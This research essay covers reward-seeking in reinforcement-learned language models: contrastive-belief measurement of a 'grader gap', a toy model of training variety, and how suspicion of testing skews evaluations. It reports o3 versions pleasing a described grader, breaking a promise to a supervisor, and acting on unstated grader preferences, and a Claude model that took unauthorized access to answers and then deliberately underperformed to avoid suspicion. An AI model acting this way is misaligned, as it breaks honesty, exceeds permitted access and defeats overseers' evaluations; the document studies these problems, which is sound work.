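Moving the coin makes running right a bad strategy, but seeking reward still succeeds, because an agent that works out what earns reward in each level will go to the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs, such as a program that tests its code.

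One example comes from a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that had received no safety training. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

A reward-seeker and a model with the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore argue that adding environments may not remove reward-seeking. In the maze theorems' terms, if the reward is correct in every training level, no level is distinguishing for the proxy goal of seeking reward. A regret-seeking adversary would find nothing, because a capable reward-seeker has no regret in any of these levels.

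This is consistent with the minimax-regret theorem, which guarantees good results only within the specified set of levels. The danger is in situations outside that set, where there is no grader or the grader makes mistakes. For example, a reward-seeking coding agent might write sound code when good tests check it, but write code that only looks sound when the reviewer is careless.

### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

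The essay *Physics of RL* goes further and suggests that variety could make reward-seeking more likely. It offers a deliberately simple mathematical model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or relies on skills specific to that task. The average reward in one environment is then

p × x + (1 − p) × y,

where p is the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, x is the average reward of those attempts and y is the average reward of the others. Training increases p when x is larger than y. It also improves each kind of skill, and does so faster the more often the model uses it.

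Suppose reasoning about reward helps at first, so x is larger than y, but the model seldom does it. In a single environment, nearly all the practice goes into the task-specific skill, so y can catch up with x before p has grown much. If there are many environments, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between them but task-specific skills don't, then training in each environment raises p, while each task-specific skill still improves only through its own practice. With enough environments, reward-seeking becomes dominant before the task-specific skills catch up. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more environments this takes.

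This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the direct skills do. The model also assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help with attempts that do involve it, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. A reader commented that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore strengthen useful general skills instead of reward-seeking.

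The essay proposes testing the model on small language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage of reward-seeking and measure how well it transfers. In December 2026, Apollo Research published a more general framework, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It describes mathematically which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers verified it on several training pipelines and models. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and the researchers intend the framework's measurements to provide a common basis for testing them.

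### Measuring whom a model tries to please

Højmark and colleagues measured reward-seeking directly by giving two copies of the same model different information about their grader and comparing how the copies behaved. They trained each copy on artificial documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The second copy's documents swapped the two styles.

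Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. If the copy whose grader favors the style uses it in 80% of programs, and the copy whose grader disfavors it uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 points. Comparing two copies matters because documents about a style might make any model use it more, or lead it to infer that users like the style too.

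The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the growing influence was fairly specific to the grader.

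Another test put honesty in conflict with success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
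|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

*Share of runs in which the model broke its promise.*

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. When the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, the later version was more honest than the earlier one, so testing only under that condition would have suggested that training had improved honesty. On a second honesty test, about falsifying reports, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

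The method passed some checks on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points. The gap rose far less in Kimi K2.5, which was also trained to cheat but picked up the habit less strongly. The researchers also trained models to please one of three authorities: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap was in favour of the authority it had learned to please.

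These measurements support the claim that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning, but they don't test the effect of varied training environments. The later versions of o3 had trained for longer, and nobody compared equally long runs with few kinds of environment to runs with many. The trend was also stronger on some coding tests than on others, and safety training might have changed the results.

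The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the same approach to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it does count against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek reward.

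### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave at work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, testers will see a failure rate of 0.5%. If it suspects a test in only 20% of cases at work, its failure rate there will be 8%.

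More testing of the same kind doesn't solve this. After 300 trials without a failure, testers would normally be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 95% of those trials, only 15 show how it behaves when it doesn't. With no failures in 15 trials, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate for an unsuspecting model is below about 18%.

Suspicion can distort tests of reward-seeking in particular. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that were told what the grader and the user each wanted, and recognized that they were being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with the user because graders would reward that, so its answer looked like loyalty to the user. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The researchers selected these examples, so the examples show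 that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in some runs they acted on the grader's preferences without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

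Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs by training them on documents, partly to avoid this problem, because the test itself then doesn't have to mention a grader's preference. But the method requires fine-tuning the model, so testers who can only send it prompts can't use it.
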